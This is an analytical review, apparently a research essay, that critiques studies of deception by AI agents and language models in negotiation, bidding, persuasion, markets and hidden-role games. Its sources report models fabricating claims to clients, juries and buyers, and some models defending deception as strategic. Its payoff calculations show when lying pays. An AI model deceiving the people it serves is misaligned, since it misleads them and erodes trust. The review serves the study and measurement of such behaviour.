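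Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the negotiation game but could not reproduce the original result for symbols, even with help from Cao and colleagues. In their runs, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, with or without the symbols. To find out why, they replaced the symbols with a choice to reveal or hide each part of a proposal. The second agent revealed much of its proposals, while the first hid all of its own. Hiding made sense for the first agent because it was already winning and open proposals led to a more even split.

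The next experiment changed how a game ends. Originally an agent could accept any offer, and the second agent had learned to accept every one. Under the new rule, the game ended only when one agent repeated the other's last proposal. Both agents did badly without communication and better when they could exchange symbols, but they still earned only a small part of the possible reward.

Individual messages could still have been misleading even though both agents gained on average. But a sender can deceive only if the hearer acts on its messages, and a hearer that learns will keep doing so only if this has helped it often enough. An agent that does better by staying silent, like the one that moved first, never gives the hearer a chance to learn that listening helps.

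### Messages that change nobody's behaviour

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signalling", where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from "positive listening", where they change what the hearer does. It shows that learning agents can develop positive signalling without positive listening, which makes it easy to mistake an ignored message for a successful one.

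In an experiment by Lowe and colleagues, two agents exchanged messages and then chose actions at the same time, with payoffs that changed at random every round. One agent learned to send messages that predicted its next action. The researchers then trained agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery. The table shows how closely messages were related to the sender's own actions, with 0 meaning no relation.

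| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Hearer receives random messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Separate networks for talking and acting | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Lowe and colleagues found that the relationship between an agent's messages and its actions was just as strong when no other agent could hear the messages. The relationship arose because each agent used the same network to choose both, and it nearly disappeared when the agents used separate networks.

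Listening can be tested directly by holding a situation fixed, changing only the message and comparing the hearer's responses. In one such test, the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. Holding the situation fixed matters because an average over many games can hide listening. Suppose a speaker always announces its move truthfully and the hearer always makes the best reply. If the payoffs vary at random, each announcement leads to each reply equally often over many games, so the hearer would wrongly appear to ignore the speaker.

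The same test works for deception. A researcher can give the hearer the false message and the true one in the same situation, see whether the hearer acts differently, and then play out both games to see whether the sender gains. Floreano and colleagues did the first part of this test with their robots. They placed each robot 50 cm from a stationary robot with its blue light on and checked whether it moved closer, so their evidence that the robots still followed the light is fairly strong.

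Switching off the messages of trained agents is a less reliable test. Lowe and colleagues point out that a network may then play badly because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages carried no information.

Training agents without the channel from the start, as Lowe and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem but also removes the benefits of honest talk, which can be large. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), some pairs of negotiating language models could talk and others could not. Under competitive conditions, talking raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%, and the share of rounds in which pairs stayed within the available supply from 21.8% to 69.5%.

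In the stricter comparison, both agents can talk but one has to be truthful. This is difficult to arrange when agents invent their own symbols, because nobody can tell which messages are true until the agents settle on what the symbols mean. Language models start with words that already have meanings, so a researcher can identify a false statement and correct it before the hearer receives it.

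## Language models competing for a judge's choice

When two suppliers compete for a contract, they address their claims mainly to the client, which is not competing with either of them. The client wants the better offer, so it has good reason to listen. It may also be easy to deceive, because it knows less about each supplier than the supplier does.

Two studies of language models competing for a judge's choice report that the models become less truthful as they adapt to win. Neither study corrected the false statements to see whether the models would still have won.

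### The Bidding Arena

For *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues built the Bidding Arena, a set of 50 contests in which two bidders compete for a client's business. The client states what it needs, and each bidder has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and delivery times. In one contest, neither bidder can honestly promise what the client wants. The client, who owns a clothing brand, wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Bidder A, a junior developer, charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days. Bidder B, a senior developer, can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

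OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the client. It sees only what the bidders write, and is instructed to judge whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which one offers better terms and which sounds trustworthy. Another copy of GPT-4o compares the bidders' statements with their private profiles and counts the false claims. Two people reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with 96% of the client's choices.

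Six leading models from 2025 played the bidders. One version of their instructions allowed them to misrepresent themselves, and the other did not mention deception. When each bidder submitted a single proposal, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 98% of sessions, but won at most 12% of them.

These win rates are for bidder A. Bidder B's, given in an appendix, were at most 8%. The two bidders' rates average about 5%, but they should average 50% because the client was instructed to name one of them as the winner. Perhaps the client often rejected both bidders, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

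In a second format, the bidders questioned each other over several turns, and one of them always won. Permission to deceive lowered bidder A's win rate in six of the seven pairings and left it unchanged in the other. Kimi won 80% of its contests against Qwen without permission and 66% with it, although the standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points. Ying and colleagues conclude that restraint works better than indiscriminate lying.

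Both bidders had permission to deceive, and Qwen won every contest that Kimi lost, so Qwen's win rate against Kimi rose from 20% to 34%. The results suggest that permission helped Qwen more than Kimi, but they do not show whether deceiving was worthwhile for either. To measure that, the researchers would have to give permission to only one bidder.

The paper also claims that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tell more elaborate lies without winning more. This claim has a similar flaw. The paper cites win rates of 12% to 20%, but those are bidder A's results in contests between two reasoning models, and the other reasoning model won the remaining 80% to 88%.

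### One revision of the instructions

The researchers then let bidder A adapt. It played a five-round session, was told whether it had won and what the client thought, analyzed why, and rewrote its own instructions. It did this once, and the model's weights did not change. The table shows the results when the instructions allowed deception.

| Model | Wins before | Wins after | False claims per session before | False claims per session after |
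|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12% | 56% | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 46% | 3.58 | 3.84 |
| Gemini | 6% | 46% | 3.40 | 3.72 |
| Grok | 10% | 42% | 3.42 | 3.84 |
| Kimi | 0% | 30% | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek | 4% | 24% | 3.17 | 3.74 |

When the instructions did not mention deception, win rates rose by 16 to 42 points.

These improvements are large, but the baseline is doubtful. It comes from the single-proposal contests, in which, puzzlingly, hardly anyone won. The bidders adapted in five-round sessions, and the paper does not report which format the final tests used. If those tests also had several rounds, much of the rise could come from the format. The adapted models won 41% on average with permission and 37% without it. In the earlier multi-turn contests, models in the A position averaged 29% and 36%, respectively, without adapting, though possibly against different opponents.

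The opponent, Bidder B, is another source of uncertainty. The appendices describe adaptation only for Bidder A and don't name the model that played Bidder B in these tests. A weak opponent would make any revision look good, and an opponent that also adapted might have cancelled the gain.

### How much deception contributed

Even if the improvement is real, more frequent deception is unlikely to explain it. When allowed to deceive, the models already made a false claim in 90% to 98% of sessions before they adapted, so there was little room for an increase. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but Qwen, which improved most, made slightly fewer false claims per session after adapting, while DeepSeek, which improved least, had the largest increase.

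The paper also reports that the share of turns with a false claim rose after adaptation, from 70% to 82% for Qwen. But a session with a single proposal has only one turn, so the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with a false claim. For Qwen before adaptation, the paper gives 70% of turns and 94% of sessions, which makes the reported increase hard to interpret.

The bidders may have learned to tell more persuasive lies. A junior developer is more likely to win this contract by falsely promising delivery in 14 days than by exaggerating her experience, even though the number of lies is the same. The bidders may also have learned to write clearer proposals that address each of the client's requirements. Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting the false claims in the revised proposals and asking the client to choose again.

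Ying and colleagues tested three models in ten scenarios, and all the models had permission to deceive. They steered the bidders' revisions by advising some to win at any cost and others not to lie and to win by being the best option. Kimi won 90% of its contests after the advice to win at any cost, and Gemini won all of its contests after the advice not to lie.

However, Gemini's perfect record does not show that honesty can win, because bidders given the second kind of advice still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. With that advice, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, almost as many as Kimi made after the advice to deceive (5.5) and more than the roughly 3.7 that models made when they revised without advice. The paper interprets the high figure as more intense rhetoric, but it defines the figure as the number of false claims.

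Most of the falsehoods were apparently deliberate. The models assessed their own statements, and those that had revised without advice or with honest advice recognised every deception the auditor had found. After the advice to deceive, Gemini acknowledged only 67% of its deceptions and Qwen only 70%. Some models admitted to deception but defended it as bluffing or as strategically necessary.

The paper describes deception as evolutionarily stable, which in game theory means that once almost everyone uses it, the few who try something else do worse. A single revision by one bidder cannot show this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that agents in the Bidding Arena revise themselves individually, without selection across a population.

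The claim could still be true for a credulous client. Suppose the client believes every promise and picks at random between equally attractive offers. Two honest bidders each win half the time, and so do two liars, but a liar always beats an honest bidder. Lying adds 50 percentage points to a bidder's chance of winning, whether or not the other bidder lies. If both lie, neither wins more often than if both were honest, and the client may end up with a supplier that cannot deliver.

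The study's test of transfer is more informative. Bidders revised their instructions after one scenario and used them in nine new ones. Without revision, they won 11% to 22% of the new contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after advice to be honest.

Qwen's two results differ by the equivalent of three scenarios out of nine. If each scenario counts as one observation, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The researchers repeated each run three times, but repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one.

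The test does support the more modest conclusion that a bidder can learn from one contest how to win this client's approval in others. A test run before the bidder adapts would miss this ability. In this small sample, deceptive instructions transferred at least as well as supposedly honest ones. This is plausible because a bidder can promise whatever a client asks for in any contest, while an honest pitch depends on the bidder's actual strengths.

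### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models' weights rather than their instructions. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 buyers, voters or readers, each with a short biography.

For each product, candidate or news article, the model wrote two messages and the audience voted. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message, and the other taught it to also predict the audience's comments on both messages. Throughout, the model had instructions to stay faithful to its source, such as the product description.

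El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on new items, and used GPT-4o to flag misleading messages. In sales, GPT-4o looked for deceptive marketing. In the other two markets, it looked for numbers that were not in the source, including any that were true. The table shows how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%. In cells with two values, the first is for imitation alone and the second is for training that included comments.

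| Market | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% |
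| Social media | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |

The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The two figures also come from different training runs, and deceptive marketing rose by 5.7% in the run that gained 6.3 points. For elections, the abstract similarly reports Llama's gain alongside Qwen's rise in disinformation.

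Misleading content and success rose together in most cases, but the rise in misleading content was too small to explain most of the gain in success. When Llama also learned from comments, the share of its pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misleading grew by 0.32 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, Llama's win rate would have risen by only 0.32 points, but it rose by 5.9. In a small check, GPT-4o missed two of ten pitches that people judged misleading. If it missed half of all such pitches, the most they could have added would still be only about 0.6 points. Deception could have mattered most in Qwen's social media posts, but by the same calculation it explains at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained.

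The models could also win more often without becoming more misleading. Llama's social media posts won more often after training, although fewer of them contained unsupported numbers. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. Win rates rose in all 12 training runs, by 2.4 to 8.8 points, but unsupported numbers in campaign statements did not become more common on average.

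El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between performance and misleading content in eight of ten cases. Each correlation is based on at most three versions of a model, one untrained and two trained, so it shows little more than that both quantities rose. Training may have favoured specific, vivid writing, which appeals to an audience but also makes invented details more likely. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, a detail missing from the product description. The pitch could have won because of that detail or because of its style.

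People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain was not limited to simulated buyers. The comparisons involved only 38 people and 49 products, so the choices were not fully independent and the result is less certain than the paper's calculation implies. The test also did not distinguish the effect of false claims from the effect of better writing.

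### Penalising manipulation during training

In the closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show more about what misleading tactics contribute. They trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, and its reward depended on how much the juror's stated probability of convicting rose.

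Before training, the smaller model raised the belief of a juror who started at 10% by an average of 49 percentage points, and the larger model raised it by 37. Training increased the average to 86 for both. Fabricated claims increased from about one per case to more than six. In a separate analysis of 8,800 transcripts, Wei and colleagues found that false information and misrepresentation were associated with larger shifts in belief, even after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were too.

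Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of manipulative tactic the prosecutor used in a case. The number of kinds fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Training improved persuasion by 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% without the penalty.

This suggests that manipulation contributed substantially to the original gains. The penalty also covered coercive tactics such as threats, which the models reduced more than falsehoods, so the result does not isolate the effect of deception. The comparison is also inexact because the penalised prosecutors received definitions of the tactics and trained for longer.

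A penalised model may also do worse because it has not learned to persuade honestly. Wei and colleagues first trained some prosecutors on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, then applied the same penalty. These prosecutors became 31% and 49% more persuasive, while their use of manipulative tactics fell by 72% and 61%. The benefit of manipulation therefore depends partly on how well the model can persuade honestly.

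Some of the fabrications may not have been lies, because as training continued, the prosecutors became worse at recognising that their own invented claims were false. The claims could still be deceptive, because training rewarded their effect on the juror's beliefs. After being taught to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, the models still used about as many manipulative tactics.

### Judges that cannot verify claims

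Neither the client in the Bidding Arena nor El and Zou's simulated audiences could check claims before choosing. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. These results probably overstate the value of deception in settings where judges can easily check claims.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of false claims on such a judge more directly. They had four AI models act as buyers and choose between two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features added. The least credulous model chose the dishonest listing 80% of the time with one invented feature and at least 90% of the time with several. The other three chose it at least 95% of the time.

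An indifferent buyer would choose each listing half the time, so the false features raised the seller's chance of being chosen by 30 to 50 percentage points. The listing with false features was also longer, which may explain part of the effect. True additional features might have worked just as well, but a seller whose product has none would have to invent them.

The rule for punished deception shows how much checking would remove this incentive. Suppose a false claim raises a seller's chance of a sale from 50% to 100% if the buyer believes it, and lowers the chance to zero if the buyer checks. Lying then improves the seller's chance only if buyers check less than half the time. If a believed claim raises the chance only to 60%, lying hurts the seller once buyers check more than one claim in six.

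However, buyers have to use the opportunity to check. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI traders as misaligned. Most of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, which persisted even though verification was available.

When buyers can discover the truth only after a purchase, reputations may protect later buyers. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a market with 12 used-car sellers, some of whom advertise poor cars as better ones, and buyers who rate them after each sale. When buyers could see these ratings, deceptive sellers together earned less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them (an equal share would have been 25%) and 10% to 17% when there were nine (an equal share would have been 75%). These figures do not measure what deception gained or cost the sellers, since an honest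 seller with the same poor cars might also have earned little.

A seller could also make a claim more credible by accepting a penalty if it turns out to be false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a market where sellers can attach a warrant that allows verification after purchase. If the penalty for failing verification is large, a warrant works like a bet in poker, because a dishonest seller stands to lose more from it than an honest one.

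Yang and colleagues studied a platform that sees complaints but never learns whether a product description was true. It lowers a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. With τ at about 7.5%, a seller with a 7% complaint rate loses nothing. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because the researchers assume that buyers scrutinise their claims less. With λ at 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as a seller with none.

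The penalty alone barely changed how much the AI sellers fabricated. They fabricated less when each fall in reputation also triggered a note telling them to reconsider their recent actions. The note did not mention honesty, and a generic note sent at the same times had almost no effect. When the reminder stayed in the seller's memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points for two models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. An AI seller may therefore keep making false claims after they start to reduce its sales, because it does not connect the losses with what it wrote.

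## Language models in games with hidden roles or hidden information

An impostor's win rate in Among Us does not show how much its deception contributed, because researchers have no honest impostors to compare with deceptive ones. An impostor that admits its role loses the next vote, whereas a seller in the market experiments could describe its product honestly and might still make a sale.

In Among Us, one or more impostors hide in a larger crew. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or by voting out every impostor. Impostors kill crewmates when nobody is watching, and win once there are as many impostors as surviving crewmates. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject.

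### How much the rules decide

Impostors can win most games even if talk has no effect. Suppose nobody finishes tasks, the impostors kill one crewmate before each meeting, and each meeting ejects a random survivor. With three crewmates and one impostor, the first kill leaves two crewmates and the impostor. The only vote then has a one in three chance of ejecting the impostor, who otherwise wins. The same reasoning gives the following results for larger games.

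| Crewmates | Impostors | Impostors win under random voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 6 | 1 | 63% |
| 6 | 2 | 77% |
| 5 | 2 | 92% |
| 5 | 3 | 94% |

The crew can also win by completing tasks, so the true baselines for impostor win rates are lower and depend on how quickly the crew works. An impostor win rate of 70% could therefore be poor or impressive, depending on the set-up.

The software around a model also affects how often deceivers win. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process both images and text in a version of Among Us built inside the video game Minecraft, with six crewmates and two impostors. The study varied how the agents stored past events and planned ahead. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini played every role, the impostors won 60% of games against crewmates with one combination of memory and planning and 25% against crewmates with another,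 over 48 games each. The impostors used the same 16 settings in both cases, so the 35-point difference came from the crew. With a Qwen model in every role, the same change raised the impostors' win rate from 44% to 52%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Crewmates won 105 games in this experiment, 98 by finishing their tasks and 7 by voting. Crewmates played by GPT-4.1-mini never won by voting. The impostors may have been very good at talking their way out of suspicion, or the crewmates may have been so bad at finding them that the impostors hardly needed to talk, but we can't tell which from win rates. In a smaller test, a pair of impostors killed nobody and still won because the rules give impostors the win if time runs out.

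Ahn and colleagues had 12 models play 1,152 games in both roles. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates. The correlation was 0.71, so win rate in one role accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Crewmates have little reason to deceive, so the shared half probably reflects general skill at the game.

A rating system can adjust for the strength of the opponents. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, tested 18 models and rated their deceptive skill with a version of Elo, the system that ranks chess players. In standard Elo, a player rated D points above its opponent should score

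1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

or 64% if D is 100. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.71, since a model can rank high in both roles and still be stronger in one of them.

An Elo rating depends on who wins, not how, so an impostor that kills efficiently and says little of use could earn the same rating as one that persuades the crew to eject an innocent player.

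### Vague talk and outright lies

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* is the largest study of what impostors say in Among Us. It covers 1,100 games, 100 in each of 11 set-ups with four to eight players. Llama 3.2, a 2024 model from Meta, played every role. At each meeting, the surviving players spoke in three rounds before voting. They produced more than a million tokens (words or parts of words) of dialogue in total.

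Google's Gemini sorted the utterances into types of deception. Falsification means stating something false, such as an invented alibi. Concealment means leaving out relevant facts, and equivocation means using vague language that is technically true but misleading. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 utterances.

| Type | Share of utterances classed as deceptive | Correlation with number of ejections | Odds ratio for winning |
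|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Falsification | 2.2% | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

The remaining 6% were missing or impossible to interpret. An odds ratio below 1 means that games with more utterances of that type were won less often. None of the three odds ratios differs significantly from 1.

The researchers conclude that the models tend to equivocate rather than lie, perhaps because safety training penalises plain falsehoods more than evasion. But the share of equivocation is hard to interpret because the categories don't include honest statements, and equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who have nothing to hide. Gemini may well have labelled much ordinary vagueness as deception.

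The models also made few claims that could have been lies. About 98% of all utterances were directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. The impostors stated something as fact in 1.7% of their utterances, and the crewmates in 0.5% of theirs. Llama 3.2 may have told few lies because it said little about what had happened.

The claim that deception rises under social pressure rests on the correlation with ejections. If that correlation uses the number of deceptive utterances per game, game length could explain it. A game with three ejections has at least three meetings, each with three rounds of talk, so it contains more utterances of every kind than a game with one ejection. Deception could also cause ejections, if evasive answers made players suspicious. A better test of pressure would compare the share of the same impostor's statements that are deceptive before and after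 an accusation.

The odds ratios also do not show that lying fails to help. The games averaged about 32 utterances, so even if Gemini classed all of them as deceptive, there was less than one falsification per game on average. The reported p-value of 0.33 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 1.22 for the odds ratio for falsification. For a player with an even chance of winning, one more lie could therefore be associated with a drop to 35% or a rise to 55%.

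Even a narrow interval would not show whether lying helps impostors, since they may lie mostly when they are already in trouble. By contrast, the study gives good evidence that talking more did not help the crew. Crew victories had almost no relation to the number of discussions or the length of the utterances, but they were clearly related to the number of ejections.

### Deception without words

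Impostors can also mislead the crew through their actions between meetings. Ahn and colleagues identified 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, such as pretending to do a task, waiting until no witness is near before killing, and inventing an alibi. They then used a language model to count these behaviours in each game.

| Behaviour | Correlation with impostors winning, 192 games |
|---|---|
| Killing when no witness is near | 0.43 |
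| Fleeing after a killing | 0.41 |
| Choosing not to report a body | 0.27 |
| Accusing the accuser | 0.16 |
| Inventing an alibi | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a task | −0.07 |

Ahn and colleagues take this as a sign that deceptive actions contribute more to winning than deceptive talk. However, the first two behaviours involve a killing, and every killing brings the impostors closer to victory, so impostors who kill more often would win more often even if they fooled nobody. A fairer test would compare games with the same number of killings to see whether impostors who hid them better won more often.

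Pretending to do tasks had no clear relation to winning in those 192 games. In the 12-model experiment, however, the three models that won most often as impostors did it 12.6 times per game, and the three that won least often did it 1.9 times. The correlation with win rate across these six models is 0.72, but a value that high could easily arise by chance with so few models, and only the best and worst of them. Stronger models may fake tasks more often and win for other reasons. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviours they call deceptive may reflect general competence at the game.

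### Are models harder to catch than people?

Where win rates are a poor measure of deception, a researcher can instead measure how well an observer identifies the hidden players. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) did this for Mafia, a game much like Werewolf that is played entirely by talking and voting. Ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafia, played 35 games, deciding for themselves when to speak. GPT-4-Turbo then read the daytime discussions, with the roles removed, and guessed which two players were mafia. It did the same for 28 games between people recruited online.

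| | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia player | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both mafia players | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

These results are weak evidence for Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people do. The games between people had slightly fewer players, which made guessing easier. The detector beat chance by 14.5 points on the models' games and 18.3 on the people's, a difference of about 4 points rather than 6.

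That difference is also well within what chance would produce. The averages use 111 and 87 transcripts, but these come from only 35 and 28 games, with transcripts of the same game ending after the first, second, third and fourth day. The standard error of the difference is therefore roughly 13 points, and it would be about 7 even if all the transcripts were independent. By the fourth day the order reverses, and the detector names at least one mafia player in 78% of nine model games and 62.5% of eight human games.

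The two sets of transcripts also differ in length. The models wrote about 110 words per message and nearly 30,000 per game, while the people wrote about 6 per message and 430 per game. A longer transcript gives a detector more evidence, but it may make the useful parts harder to find. A detector can also fail to identify the mafia because the innocent players look just as suspicious.

Kao and colleagues treat everything a mafia player says as a lie, because the role is deceptive. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tells of a Lying Machine* that this is wrong, because a wolf in Werewolf may state facts and a villager may say something false by mistake. Wolves also know who their teammates are and have a different goal, which can change how they talk even when they tell the truth.

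Their own study covers 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. To make the comparison fairer, they left out players with special roles, who have to report things that ordinary players do not know. Ordinary wolves still used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than ordinary villagers. They also appeared to use more emotional language, but almost all of that difference came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Five models read one statement at a time and judged whether a wolf or a villager had made it. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

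Statements therefore carry some information about roles, but none of these measures shows whether a particular statement was false or whether anyone believed it.

### What an accusation does to the hearer

In Werewolf, a wolf that accuses a villager is trying to change what the other villagers believe. Earlier work that trained agents to play the game mainly judged them by wins and losses, which do not show whether an accusation changed those beliefs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured changes in belief more directly. From 200 seven-player games, they took 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. For each message, they gave a model the game so far from the viewpoint of a surviving player on the village side. The model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (certainly a villager) to 3 (certainly a wolf). It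 then read the message and reported how far each rating should move, also from −3 to 3.

The table gives the average results for direct accusations over 40 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters.

| | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Change in suspicion of the target | +0.98 | +0.74 |
| Change in suspicion of the accuser | −0.51 | −0.34 |

A wolf's accusation raised suspicion of its target about three quarters as much as a villager's did, and it also lowered suspicion of the wolf. Models with at least 30 billion parameters barely lowered their suspicion of the wolf (−0.08), but they still became more suspicious of the target (+0.66).

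Some of these changes are toward true beliefs, since wolves sometimes accuse other wolves. The figures would measure deception better if they separated these accusations from those against villagers.

Trust made a large difference. The next table shows how far direct accusations and milder suspicions moved the target's rating.

| Model's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a wolf |
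|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 |

A player who trusts a villager and a wolf equally has no reason to respond differently to their accusations, so the mistake was trusting the wolf. Yang and colleagues instead see the equal response as a failure to consider that the accuser may be lying. As in Sobel's 1985 model, the wolf benefits from appearing honest first and using the trust later.

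The models make a clearer error when they distrust the accuser. If a player is probably a wolf, an accusation from that player is a reason to think the target innocent, at least when wolves mostly accuse villagers. On average, the models still became slightly more suspicious of the target. When the accuser was a wolf, only models with at least 30 billion parameters became less suspicious of the target (by 0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (by 0.47).

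The size of these effects may depend on how they were measured. When a model reads an accusation and is asked how much its beliefs changed, it may report some change because the question seems to imply that there should be one. Giving the model an irrelevant message with the same instructions would show how much of the reported change comes from the question. The tests also stop before the vote. A rise of about one point on a seven-level scale could decide who leaves the game if two players looked equally suspicious, or make no difference if everyone already agreed.

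Researchers could measure how often the wolf's accusation changes the result by playing out each game both with the accusation and with a neutral remark in its place. This would be the closest measure of the gain from deception in a game where the wolf's role rules out honesty. The same replacement would help show whether agents trained to talk better win more because of what they say or because they vote better.

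### Games in which players can choose honesty

Another way to avoid the problem is to let players decide whether to deceive. *LieCraft*, a framework by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues designed to address limitations of earlier game-based tests, appears to let models choose between a cooperative and a treacherous role. This would show how often a model opts for deception, but not by itself what the model gains from it, because the two roles have different goals and models that choose one may differ in skill from models that choose the other.

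John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players place coloured chips on piles and try to capture them, and need allies whom they must eventually betray. The game has no hidden roles. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes 162 games between AI models. The evidence is weak because it comes from the experimenters' own website, not a reviewed paper. Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a page of results on the same site, covers 146 of the games and gives these win rates.

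| | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

When players could not talk, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, did best in short games and Gemini did best in long ones. When they could talk, Gemini was narrowly ahead in short games and far ahead in long ones. The order therefore reverses only in silent games, although the page presents the reversal as evidence that deceptive ability grows with the complexity of the game. The page's chart seems to show a reversal in talking games too, but its figures for short talking games are those of the silent games.

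The percentages for 7 chips are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten games per condition, so Gemini's rise from 70% to 90% when talk was allowed may be only two extra wins. The short games are more informative because their percentages fit 43 games per condition. Gemini won 4 of those without talk and 15 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. But in the games with talk, all four models could talk, not just Gemini, and nobody separated honest offers from false ones. A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that 605 people played against AI opponents and won 88.4% of the time, so Gemini's lead may partly reflect weak opposition.

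### Withholding, lying and announcing

Four Bridges, a 2026 game from the company Kradle AI, is simple enough that one can calculate the value of each kind of message. Four agents each cross to one of four rooms. One room is deadly and the other three contain food. An agent alone in a food room eats two apples, two agents together eat one each, and three or more eat none. Only one agent knows which room is deadly.

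The informed agent wants a food room to itself. Suppose it picks one, and k other agents each enter that room independently with probability p. It then eats on average

2(1 − p)^k + kp(1 − p)^(k−1)

apples. The first term covers the case in which it is alone, and the second the case in which it has one companion.

If the informed agent tells everyone which room is deadly and the others choose at random among the three food rooms, k is 3 and p is 1/3, so it gets an average of 28/27, or 1.04, apples. If it says nothing, the others choose among all four rooms, so p falls to 1/4 and the average rises to 1.27. If it lies to send one agent to the deadly room and tells the other two the truth, k is 2 and p is 1/3, so the average is 1.33.

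| What the informed agent does | Average apples |
|---|---|
| Tells everyone which room is deadly | 1.04 |
| Says nothing | 1.27 |
| Lies to one agent and tells two the truth | 1.33 |
| Lies to one agent and says nothing to the other two | 1.50 |
| Convinces everyone that its own room is deadly | 2.00 |

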